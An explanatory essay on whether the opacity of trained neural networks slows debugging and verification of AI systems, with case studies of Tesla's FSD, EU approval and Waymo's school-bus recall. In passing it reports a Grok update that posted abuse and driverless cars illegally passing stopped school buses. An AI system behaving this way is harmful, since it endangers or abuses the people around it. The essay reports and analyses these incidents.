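# Opacity of trained neural networks as a bottleneck in debugging and verification

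## What changes when weights replace code

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than a programmer. It typically starts from random values, runs the network on examples, measures the error and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. In tasks such as recognising speech or translating text, the result works better than anything programmers have written by hand. But the weights can't be read as instructions. Neural networks are called opaque because an engineer can inspect every weight and still be unable to say why the network gave a certain answer, or what it will do with an input that nobody has tried.

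Opacity matters for the work needed before a finished system can be used. Debugging means finding the cause of a known fault, removing it and confirming that the fault is gone. Verification means producing evidence, by test or by proof, that a system meets a stated requirement. Aviation and medicine often also require certification, in which a regulator formally accepts that evidence as a condition of use. The question of whether this work now determines how quickly AI reaches the public is a new form of an older dispute about ordinary software.

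### The software bottleneck

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, argued that no single development would by itself make programming ten times more productive, reliable or simple within a decade. Hardware price-performance had improved by six orders of magnitude in thirty years, but Brooks argued that the hard part of software is specifying, designing and testing an intricate structure of concepts, which faster machines do little to help. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a similar point against people who expected machine intelligence to follow from Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power at a given cost. In *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000), he called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends", and complained that old code comes to dominate any large program. He saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough to overcome such problems. On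 this view, people would have to write an intelligent machine's software, and people write and debug slowly.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's targets, replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, slower than hardware but still exponentially. He also argued that neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods let a system grow more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. If a machine can learn the program from examples, nobody needs to write it. Lanier had already responded to a similar idea from colleagues who imagined a neural network that would grow until it could rewrite its own operating system. He answered that the layers of a system that change quickly never seem to change very much. Trained networks have since replaced hand-written programs in whole fields, so Kurzweil seems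 to have been right that programs could be learned instead of written. But he conceded in the same passage that such methods often produce behaviour their designer cannot predict.

### One rule in code and in weights

Take an invented controller for a greenhouse, which should open the vents above 20 degrees. In code the rule might read:

```
if temperature > 20:
    open_vents()
```

Suppose the grower now wants the vents to open at 18 degrees. The programmer searches the text for "open_vents", finds the line, changes 20 to 18 and tries a few temperatures near the new limit. A comparison of the old and new versions shows that only this number changed, so the lines for watering and lighting are the same as before. Readable logic here means program text in which a person can find, follow and change the rule behind a behaviour.

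A very small network could make the same decision by computing a score from the temperature *t* and opening the vents whenever the score is above zero:

```
score = 0.3 × max(0, t − 5) − 0.2 × max(0, t − 10) − 2.5
```

The max operation, which turns negative values into zero, is standard in neural networks. Above 10 degrees the formula reduces to 0.1*t* − 2, which crosses zero at exactly 20. So the network follows the rule, but the number 20 appears nowhere in the network. The limit depends on all the constants together. Raising 0.3 to 0.31 moves the limit to about 18.6 degrees, which is not obvious from the size of the change.

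In a network this small, a line of algebra still recovers the rule. That doesn't work for a network with millions of weights, which would also combine temperature with wind, humidity and time of day in the same sums, so a weight that shifts the temperature limit may also shift what happens in a storm. The usual repair is to add examples of vents opening at 19 degrees and train again, which can change all the weights at once. Developers then have to look for regressions, behaviours that worked before the change and fail after it. Because the change can affect any part of the network, it is hard to know when they have checked enough.

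### Karpathy's "Software 2.0"

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, called this switch "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of that title. Software 1.0 is code that people write. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, such as matching a dataset of inputs and outputs or winning at Go, sketches the structure of a network, and lets a computer search for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy compared training to compilation, which turns source code into a file a machine can run. The dataset becomes the main part of the source code, and most of the "programming" is collecting, cleaning and labelling data.

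Andrej Karpathy's essay "Software 2.0" listed many advantages of replacing code with trained weights. A typical network consists mostly of two operations, multiplying matrices and replacing negative values with zero, so it is easy to move between machines and to build into chips. Every run takes the same amount of computation and memory, which nearly rules out infinite loops and memory leaks. An engineer who needs double the speed can remove half the network's channels and retrain, though the result "works a bit worse". Engineers can also join two separately trained modules and tune them as one. Above all, Karpathy argued, networks were already better than any code a person could write for images, sound and speech.

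Some of these points make a network easier to check than code, and others make it harder. Uniform operations and fixed running time remove kinds of bugs that can take a C++ programmer weeks to fix. But merging modules into one whole removes the boundaries where an engineer would normally start looking for a fault.

Karpathy acknowledged that large networks work well, "but it's very hard to tell how", and that in many fields people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can also "silently fail", for example by absorbing a bias in the training data. When a network fails on a rare case, the remedy is to add more labelled examples of it. Karpathy asked who would build the counterparts of debuggers and version control for this kind of work.

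The data scientist Vicki Boykis objected that software is best understood by people who know how it came about and can change its source. In *Data ex machina*, she asked what happens when nobody understands why a network cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. She divided building a network into six steps: data collection, data cleaning, feature selection, network design, training and evaluation. She thought the computer could really take over only design and training, which left people to do the rest, including evaluation, where debugging and verification happen.

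### The argument and its premises

The case for opacity as a bottleneck rests on four premises:

1. The most capable AI systems get their behaviour from training.
2. Systems that get their behaviour from training are opaque.
3. Opacity slows debugging and verification.
4. Deployment waits for debugging and verification.

If all four premises are true, opacity delays deployment, but checking may still not be the pacing step, the stage that must be shortened to bring release forward. Checking is the pacing step only if it causes a longer delay than anything else a release may need, such as factory capacity, trained staff or a change in the law. Anyone making the bottleneck argument therefore needs to compare these delays as well as establish the four premises.

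The premise about opacity also needs some care, because the word covers several things. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, separates two kinds. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output *y* for input *x*. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its weights came about from the training data. (He sets aside opacity in the software that implements an algorithm and in the hardware that runs it, which the philosopher Creel had distinguished earlier.)

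To find the causes, Søgaard starts from models that most people regard as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a nested set of if-else questions), and adds one typical property of neural networks at a time. He finds that size makes a model unreadable, since no reader could follow a tree with a million nested conditions. A small model stays readable even with continuous values, nonlinear functions, or internal variables that have no fixed meaning. This fits the greenhouse formula, which is continuous and nonlinear but can still be analysed with algebra. Training-opacity comes instead from training on small batches of data whose order affects the outcome, so even a network with two weights can have it. Søgaard admits he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

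Inference-opacity makes it harder to find the cause of a fault, and training-opacity makes it harder to repair, since an engineer who edits the dataset, Karpathy's "source code", cannot foresee how the edit will change the weights. Interpretability research, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, mainly addresses the first problem. Søgaard expects a trade-off in these explanations, because a summary short enough to read must leave things out and a faithful one may be too long. Cutting a million weights by 95%, for example, still leaves 50,000.

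He adds a comparison with doctors that counts against the whole argument. Every computation in a network is explicit, and in theory someone could print it out. Nobody can do that for a doctor, who may not know why she settled on a diagnosis. Hospitals employ doctors anyway, so requiring readable logic from a network that replaces a person holds it to a standard the person never met.

### Large programs are hard to read too

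If size makes a model unreadable, a large enough body of code should be unreadable too, so replacing code with weights may change less than the argument assumes. Brooks's account of software supports this objection. He described software as invisible, and held that a program has so many possible states that people struggle to enumerate them, let alone understand them. He did not expect mathematical proof to help much, because verification took so much work that few substantial programs had ever been verified, and because even a perfect proof would show only that a program meets its specification, which he considered the hardest part to get right.

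In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* (2020), the computer scientist Tomas Petricek says he thinks neural networks are harder to understand and verify than ordinary programs. He grants that a large program can also be hard to understand, and even suggests that understanding one is a different activity from understanding a small program. But people can study code or ask whoever wrote it, and someone should know, or have once known, why each line is there, whereas no one decided on any particular weight. With enough labour, people can also prove that an ordinary program matches its specification. For a network, they can verify that the arithmetic is correct, but proving anything about what the network does is "tricky". The number of paths along which data can flow through a network also grows exponentially with the number of layers.

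Locality probably matters most in practice. Programmers don't need to hold a million lines of code in mind, because they can divide a program into modules and test each one alone. They can compare two versions and read only the lines that differ, and they can change one function while leaving the others as they were. After a neural network is fully retrained, nearly all of its weights may have changed, and comparing them with the old ones tells the engineer almost nothing about behaviour. Even establishing that two networks compute the same function can be hard, because by Søgaard's count a layer with just ten weights has more than 3.5 million equivalent arrangements.

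Locality in code is a matter of degree. Brooks complained that programmers could not extend a program without creating side effects, and Lanier that pieces of software from different contexts never quite fit together. So readable logic usually shortens the search for the cause and reduces retesting, but it does not provide certainty or help when the requirement itself was wrong.

### Whether deployment waits

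In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that testers struggle to anticipate all the conditions a system will meet in use when its models are more complex and less intelligible. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think safety is a major reason adoption is slow wherever errors have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the maltreatment of children, and found that most relied on simple statistical models that were decades old.

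Their example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions during testing relied partly on doctors having already begun treatment. Somebody could in principle have spotted this mistake in a list of inputs without reading any weights, which makes the tool a less clear case of opacity than it may seem. Their other main example, self-driving, concerns the harm caused by errors more than legibility. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself for hours, while cars took over two decades to improve through a comparable loop, because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last.

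Narayanan and Kapoor also describe delays unrelated to checking. People are slow to change their habits, and factory owners took decades to profit from electric power because they first had to redesign their factories. If these delays are longer than those caused by checking, faster debugging would speed up widespread adoption very little.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes that AI adoption is slow. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones determine the speed of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a formal decision by a hospital. It also describes how the owners of the chatbot Grok released an untested update, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler"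 and posted abuse for hours. The owners briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and people kept asking it questions. The group believes AI laboratories can adopt their own newest models with almost no obstacle.

These examples weaken the premise that deployment waits, at least for general-purpose chatbots that anyone can open in a browser. They weaken it much less for aircraft or medical scanners, where the law can forbid use before approval. Even the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* credits Narayanan and Kapoor with a good point about slow adoption in safety-critical fields. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through any of the slow organisational adoption that delays careful users.

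### A 100-week project

The importance of opacity depends on how much it lengthens debugging and verification. This table uses invented numbers for a project that would take 100 weeks if written in code, with 60 weeks for writing and 40 for debugging and verification. Training a network instead cuts the writing time tenfold.

| Version of the project | Writing or training | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
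| Hand-written code | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Training, same checking | 6 weeks | 40 weeks | 46 weeks |
| Training, checking doubles | 6 weeks | 80 weeks | 86 weeks |
| Training, checking reaches 94 weeks | 6 weeks | 94 weeks | 100 weeks |

If checking still takes 40 weeks, cutting the writing from 60 weeks to 6 shortens the project from 100 weeks to 46, which makes it a little more than twice as fast. Brooks made the same calculation in general form, showing that removing one part of the work entirely cannot give a tenfold gain unless that part was more than nine tenths of the effort. If checking doubles to 80 weeks, the project takes 86 weeks and most of the benefit is gone. If checking takes 94 weeks, 2.35 times the original 40, the project takes 100 weeks again, and even instant training would save only 6 of them.

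The table does not include repeated work. Suppose the original 40-week check finds a serious fault at the very end, and the repair requires full retraining and a full second check. The total is then 6 + 40 + 6 + 40, or 92 weeks, even though neither check is slower than before. A local repair in code might have needed only a few weeks of retesting. The six weeks allowed for training may also be too low, since collecting and cleaning the data may well take longer than that.

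### Three questions for any case

Real projects seldom have such a table, and the answer may differ between a car, a chatbot, a collision-avoidance system and a medical scanner. Three questions help distinguish delays caused by opacity from other delays.

- **How long did the fault or the check take?** For a fault, the time to find the cause should stand apart from the time to repair it and to confirm the repair, because opacity can affect each of them differently.
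- **What did release wait for?** A company may release a system while a known fault is still in it, or hold back a finished one for want of a permit or a factory. In neither case was debugging the pacing step.
- **Would readable logic have shortened the wait?** A regulator that requires a year of trials may require the same year for hand-written code. If the engineers found the cause in an afternoon and then spent months on test drives that any repair would have needed, the delay came from the testing, and legible weights would have saved them an afternoon.

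## Tesla's switch from driving code to a neural network

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Through version 11, its driving decisions followed rules that Tesla's engineers had written in C++. In version 12, which Tesla rolled out from early 2024, a neural network trained on video from Tesla cars makes those decisions. Tesla has therefore had to repair the same product both with and without readable driving logic.

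Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed version 12 of FSD in a live video in August 2023. He said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). He also said that version 12 had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign, slowing down for a speed bump or giving way at a roundabout.

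Tesla keeps its source code private, so nobody outside the company can check how much hand-written code is left. Musk's claim did not hold for all driving at first. Highway driving ran on hand-written commands until the end of September 2024, months after city driving had moved to the network, according to *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing* (Hetzner, 2025). Some rules probably remain. *Article 39*, Tesla's application to European regulators, describes a set sequence of warnings for an inattentive driver, which ends with the car slowing to a stop. That sounds like ordinary code, although Tesla does not explain how it works internally. Musk's claim is most plausible if it covers only the logic that chooses the car's path and speed.

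### Why Tesla gave up code it could debug

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the decision in a talk at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said Tesla had worked with separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug". One module detected vehicles and road edges, and another planned the route between them.

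He gave two main reasons for abandoning this design. First, engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. A car that meets a large puddle may do best to swing into the oncoming lane if that lane is clear, but it is hard to state in code how bad a puddle is compared with the risk of an oncoming car. Second, the system lost information between modules, because the planning code needed the perception module's uncertainty about each object, which was difficult to pass through the whole system. In the new design, one network takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration.

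Karpathy, Elluswamy's former colleague at Tesla, had predicted this trade-off in 2017 between a model people understand and a more accurate one they don't. Rough evidence suggests that Tesla gained from the switch. Hetzner reports that drivers who log their trips on the website TeslaFSDTracker recorded 724 highway miles per critical intervention with version 13.2, against 85 with the various builds of version 12.5. In cities the figure rose from 21 miles to 40. Some of the 12.5 builds still used the old highway code, and counting only the later ones gives a much steadier improvement. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to progress between versions, but part of the jump may have come from dropping the code. The data comes from volunteers, so it isn't conclusive.

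### Repairing a fault by rule and by retraining

The stop sign illustrates the difference between the two kinds of repair. During Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely, so a network that imitates them will learn to roll through. According to Kothari, Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

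With hand-written code, an engineer would first check the drive log to see whether the perception module detected the stop sign, so she knows which module to search. If it did, she would look in the planning code for the rule about speed at the stop line. Perhaps the rule counts anything below 3 miles per hour as stopped. She would change the 3 to 0, compare the two versions and rerun the tests for intersections. She would still need some road tests, because a car that stops for longer may surprise the driver behind it.

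The network contains no such threshold, so the repair takes a longer route:

1. Engineers collect recordings of the fault and work out what the situations have in common.
2. They form a theory of which training examples produced the behaviour, or which examples were missing.
3. They gather better examples. Tesla can set triggers in customers' cars that save rare scenes, or look for moments when the network's prediction differed from what the driver did.
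4. They retrain with the new examples in some proportion to the old. With too few full stops in the data, the car may go on rolling through. With too many, it may begin to stop where there is no sign.
5. They check that the fault has gone, and then test the rest of the car's driving as well, because retraining may have changed any of it.

Opacity adds the most time to finding the cause in step 2 and retesting in step 5. Collecting examples in step 3 can also take time, but Tesla can collect them from an unusually large number of cars. Elluswamy didn't say how long any of this work takes, so it's unclear whether a typical repair takes days or months.

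### Finding the cause without readable logic

Elluswamy asked how anyone could debug a system that is a single network. He answered that engineers can prompt the same network for outputs that the car doesn't need for driving. It can produce a three-dimensional map of occupied space, the positions of other vehicles, the state of a traffic light, or a plain-language account of why it chose an action. If a car runs a red light, the engineers can check whether the network classified the light as red.

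These outputs help narrow down a fault, but unlike the outputs of the old modules, they may not be what the car acted on. In version 11, the planning code acted on what the perception module passed to it. In the new design, Elluswamy described everything except the control actions as "auxiliary". A correct traffic-light output therefore proves that the information is somewhere in the network, but the braking output may still have depended on something else, such as the movement of the car in front. A plain-language explanation may also fail to reflect what determined the braking.

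The network has many opportunities to learn such accidental dependencies. Elluswamy estimated that thirty seconds of camera images and other data amount to about two billion tokens, the units of the network's input. The network has to reduce these to about two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. He said training has to avoid spurious correlations between the input and the commands.

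He considered evaluation the hardest problem. A network can match recorded human driving closely and still drive badly, because its own actions change what the cameras see next. Random samples mostly show uneventful highway driving, so engineers also have to assemble a balanced set of test scenes, which he called tedious.

Tesla's main aid is a neural network that acts as a simulator. Given the recent past and an action, it generates what all eight cameras would show next. Engineers run it in a loop with the driving network, which lets them see how the latest driving network would handle a scene where an earlier version failed a year ago. In Elluswamy's example, the original car passed rather close to a pedestrian, while the newer network began to move aside as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene, for instance by making another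 vehicle cut across the car's path.

Replaying old failures is a sensible check for regressions and much faster than waiting for the same situation to recur on the road, but it covers only the failures already in Tesla's database. The simulator is also opaque. If its training data contained few children running into the road, it may render them badly, and the driving network could then pass a test that it would fail on a real street.

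Outsiders have little chance of documenting regressions. According to Hetzner, Tesla had never released its internal results as of January 2025. Averages from volunteers are too coarse to replace those results, since city driving can improve from 21 miles per critical intervention to 40 while the car gets worse at one type of junction.

### How many miles would show that the system is safe

If nobody can verify the driving logic by reading it, the alternative is to drive the car and count the failures. Statistics sets a minimum distance for this. Suppose a system causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which for a very small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, testers must drive so far that a system with rate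 *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

```
e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r
```

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so test cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

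The distance is no longer a problem for Tesla. In *Article 39*, Tesla reports that its customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, or about 5.5 million a day. At that rate they cover 275 million miles in about 50 days, which would be enough time for verification by driving if any miles driven with FSD counted.

But a driver was supervising these miles, so they measure the safety of the car and the driver together. Suppose drivers catch 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise kill someone. The network alone would then be a hundred times as dangerous as the supervised car, and the mileage can't show whether drivers catch 99 in 100 or 9 in 10. Tesla argues in the application that judging FSD only on how it carries out manoeuvres would misrepresent its safety, partly because drivers take over when necessary. That is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, but it means the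 same figures can't show that the car would be safe with nobody at the wheel.

Tesla also concedes that its fleet-wide figures do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the scene. If drivers tend to use FSD in easy conditions, the system will look safer than it is.

The formula also assumes a constant rate. Retraining may change that rate, so strictly the count starts again at zero with every release, and the 50 days apply only if the whole fleet runs one unchanged version throughout. TeslaFSDTracker's figures covered several builds of version 12.5 and then version 13.2 within about half a year.

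Miles driven on an older version still have some value if engineers can argue that the new version resembles it in the ways that matter. They can base that argument on the list of changed lines when the software is code, but only on test results when it is a retrained network. Opacity therefore reduces the number of old miles that can fairly count towards the 3/*r* bound, though it doesn't change the bound itself.

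### Approval in the Netherlands

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. The European Union requires approval in advance, so FSD's release there waited for verification. Reuters reports that Tesla approached the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, in late 2024.

FSD did not comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers such driver-assistance systems. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technologies that do not fit existing rules, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*. Tesla attributed part of the mismatch to the neural network. The car's path comes from a continuous probabilistic optimisation, which Tesla called "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

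The exemptions concern what the car does, so this is weaker evidence that opacity delays approval than it appears. Tesla asked for the car to be allowed to start manoeuvres without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads. It also asked for the car to be allowed to start them regardless of warnings about the driver's attention, to corner harder than the rules allow, and to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic. A system written entirely in C++ would have needed the same exemptions to do these things. RDW notes that Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-free driving on motorways.

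Almost all the evidence in Tesla's application was about behaviour. In North America, cars using FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. In Europe, Tesla's engineering vehicles drove over 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, each at a particular roundabout, crossing or traffic light, and reported a pass rate above 99% with no safety-critical events.

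The European mileage proves little by itself. Under the 3/*r* bound, 793,000 miles without a collision rules out, at 95% confidence, only a rate worse than about one collision per 264,000 miles, and an engineer was ready to intervene during those miles. The much larger American total is hard to apply to Europe, because RDW says that European cars run different software and the two versions are not comparable. Reuters also found invalid comparisons in the American safety statistics that Tesla had shown to European regulators.

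RDW says it relied on more than Tesla's figures. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD with data from recent Teslas without the system. The assessment took more than 18 months. RDW granted provisional approval, valid in the Netherlands, on 10 April 2026, according to UNN.

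Those 18 months are the clearest verification delay in Tesla's case, but it is less clear how much of the delay was due to opacity. Over 78 weeks, 3,000 hours is about 38 hours a week, roughly what one test crew works. More crews might have finished sooner, unless RDW spent much of the time waiting for Tesla. In November 2025, RDW said that Tesla was due to demonstrate compliance the following February, but that this schedule was not yet certain. Readable logic could have helped inspectors choose which situations to test, though they would presumably still have wanted to see the car drive through them.

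RDW kept collecting evidence after the approval, and required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June it said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is about 15 million miles, roughly a twentieth of the distance the bound requires for deaths. In a letter that month, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, wrote that no public evidence supported RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety. RDW had said that it could not always give details, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

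### The wait for the rest of Europe

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The responsible committee discussed the Dutch request in May, June and October 2026 without voting. Its discussions are confidential, but the objections that became public were about policy. In May, two states objected that FSD let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit. Germany also disliked the name "Full Self-Driving". On 6 October its transport minister announced an agreement with Tesla to cap the margin at 10%, and he backed fast approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

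RDW approved the new cap on 3 November, four weeks later, along with a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW regarded these as minor changes that left the approval valid, and that it found no undesirable effect on how the car drives. Tesla has not said how it implements the margin. But like the 20 degrees in the greenhouse code, the margin is one number with a known meaning, which engineers can change and an inspector can check from the driver's seat. Engineers would have had no such number to change if the complaint had been about how the car approaches cyclists.

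RDW approved another change, to the driver warnings, on 16 November, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed that the system needs further safety-related changes before EU-wide approval. On 25 November a Commission spokesperson said that the next discussion would take place on 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). A vote was possible at that meeting, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

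A rejection would cause the Dutch approval to lapse after six months, along with every national approval that rests on it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. By 15 December, eight months will have passed since the Dutch decision. No public objection has included a request for Tesla to explain its weights.

### The American investigation and driverless service

American drivers got the network more than two years before Dutch drivers did, and the main official scrutiny came after release. On 9 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced an investigation, PE25012, into FSD running red lights and entering the wrong lane. The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports Tesla had filed under a standing order, and four media reports.

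In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including how the system classified the traffic signals, whether it was right, and what manoeuvre it planned. In the old design, the modules produced this information as the car drove. For the network, Tesla presumably has to rely on the auxiliary outputs, which may not be what the car acted on. NHTSA also asked for every change related to the fault, with its date, its reason and any measured reduction in incidents. Tesla's answers should show how long such repairs take.

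During the August 2023 demonstration, Musk had to intervene when the car nearly ran a red light. The red-light investigation covers all versions of FSD, and the incidents may have different causes, so this doesn't prove that one fault lasted until 2025. In June 2026 ETSC described the investigation as still under way, and in October UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* listed it among the agency's actions against Tesla without mentioning an outcome.

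Tesla went ahead with driverless service while a possible fault in obeying traffic signals was still under investigation, even though there would be no driver to correct it. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By 19 November the service had reached Dallas, according to InsideEVs. NHTSA also has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate a petition's claim that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

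The driverless cars are now producing relevant miles, but slowly. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. If each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would take nearly four years to cover 275 million miles. The bound would strictly apply only if Tesla left the network unchanged throughout that time.

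## Waymo's repair of a school-bus fault

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns its fleet, so it can update the software without asking customers to bring cars in. When the software has a safety defect, Waymo must still file a recall report with NHTSA that describes the defect's history. Elluswamy gave no dates for Tesla's repairs, but Waymo's filings can be used to time each stage of its repair of a fault that let its cars drive past stopped school buses.

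### From the first incident to the recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

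Waymo gave its account on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The fault appeared with a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event Waymo knows of also took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. The description differs from that of the Atlanta incident, so these may be two different cars. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped buses more often, found the cause and wrote a change. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release the change ahead of the normal schedule.

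| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to the decision to deploy a repair | 22 September to 30 October 2025 | 38 days |
| Decision to the repair reaching every car | 30 October to 17 November 2025 | 18 days |
| Repair reaching every car to NHTSA's query about whether it worked | 17 November 2025 to 6 November 2026 | 354 days |

Finding the cause and writing the repair therefore took less than six weeks, and validating and installing it took less than three. Nearly a year later, nobody outside Waymo could confirm that the problem was gone.

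The recall changed nothing in the cars, which already had the new software. It came after the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, had a fix, and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

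Waymo refused to suspend service during school hours. It said its update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The cars kept carrying passengers while engineers looked for the fault and installed the repair, and while the school district and the regulator disputed whether it had worked.

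### A feature for getting out of the way

Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble until the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The repair stopped the software from ranking the goal of not holding up the bus above staying stopped for flashing lights or a stop arm.

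The feature that failed in this regression had not changed. Engineers had changed another part of the system, whose output the feature relied on. Brooks complained about the same kind of side effect in hand-written programs. An engineer could have caused the same fault by replacing one C++ prediction routine with a better one.

Opacity may still have contributed. Predicting how other drivers will behave is a natural task for a trained network, and if Waymo used one, nobody could have told from its new weights that cars would start to leave stopped buses too early. Waymo did not state in its report to NHTSA which parts of its driver it had trained and which it had written. But the repair suggests that opacity played a limited role, because Waymo's engineers could describe the fault as a conflict between two goals and removed it by changing which goal came first. That is much closer to the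 greenhouse programmer's repair than to the retraining that Tesla needs for a rolling stop.

Even perfectly readable predictions would have saved only part of the 38 days. Waymo might have saved all of them by testing the August release on a large set of recorded stops at school buses, which could have revealed the fault before September without anyone reading the weights.

Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the fault, so those miles provided no evidence about it. The fault came from a change to one component. A company that replaces its whole architecture has even less reason to count its old miles as evidence that the new system is safe.

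### Violations after the repair

In a memo of 20 November, Austin's school district first complained that the repair had failed. It counted five violations after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. But Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, which weakens the complaint.

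That can't explain what happened in January 2026. On the morning of the 12th, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then prompted a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who advises cars in unclear situations, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the stop. Another Waymo incident, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route.

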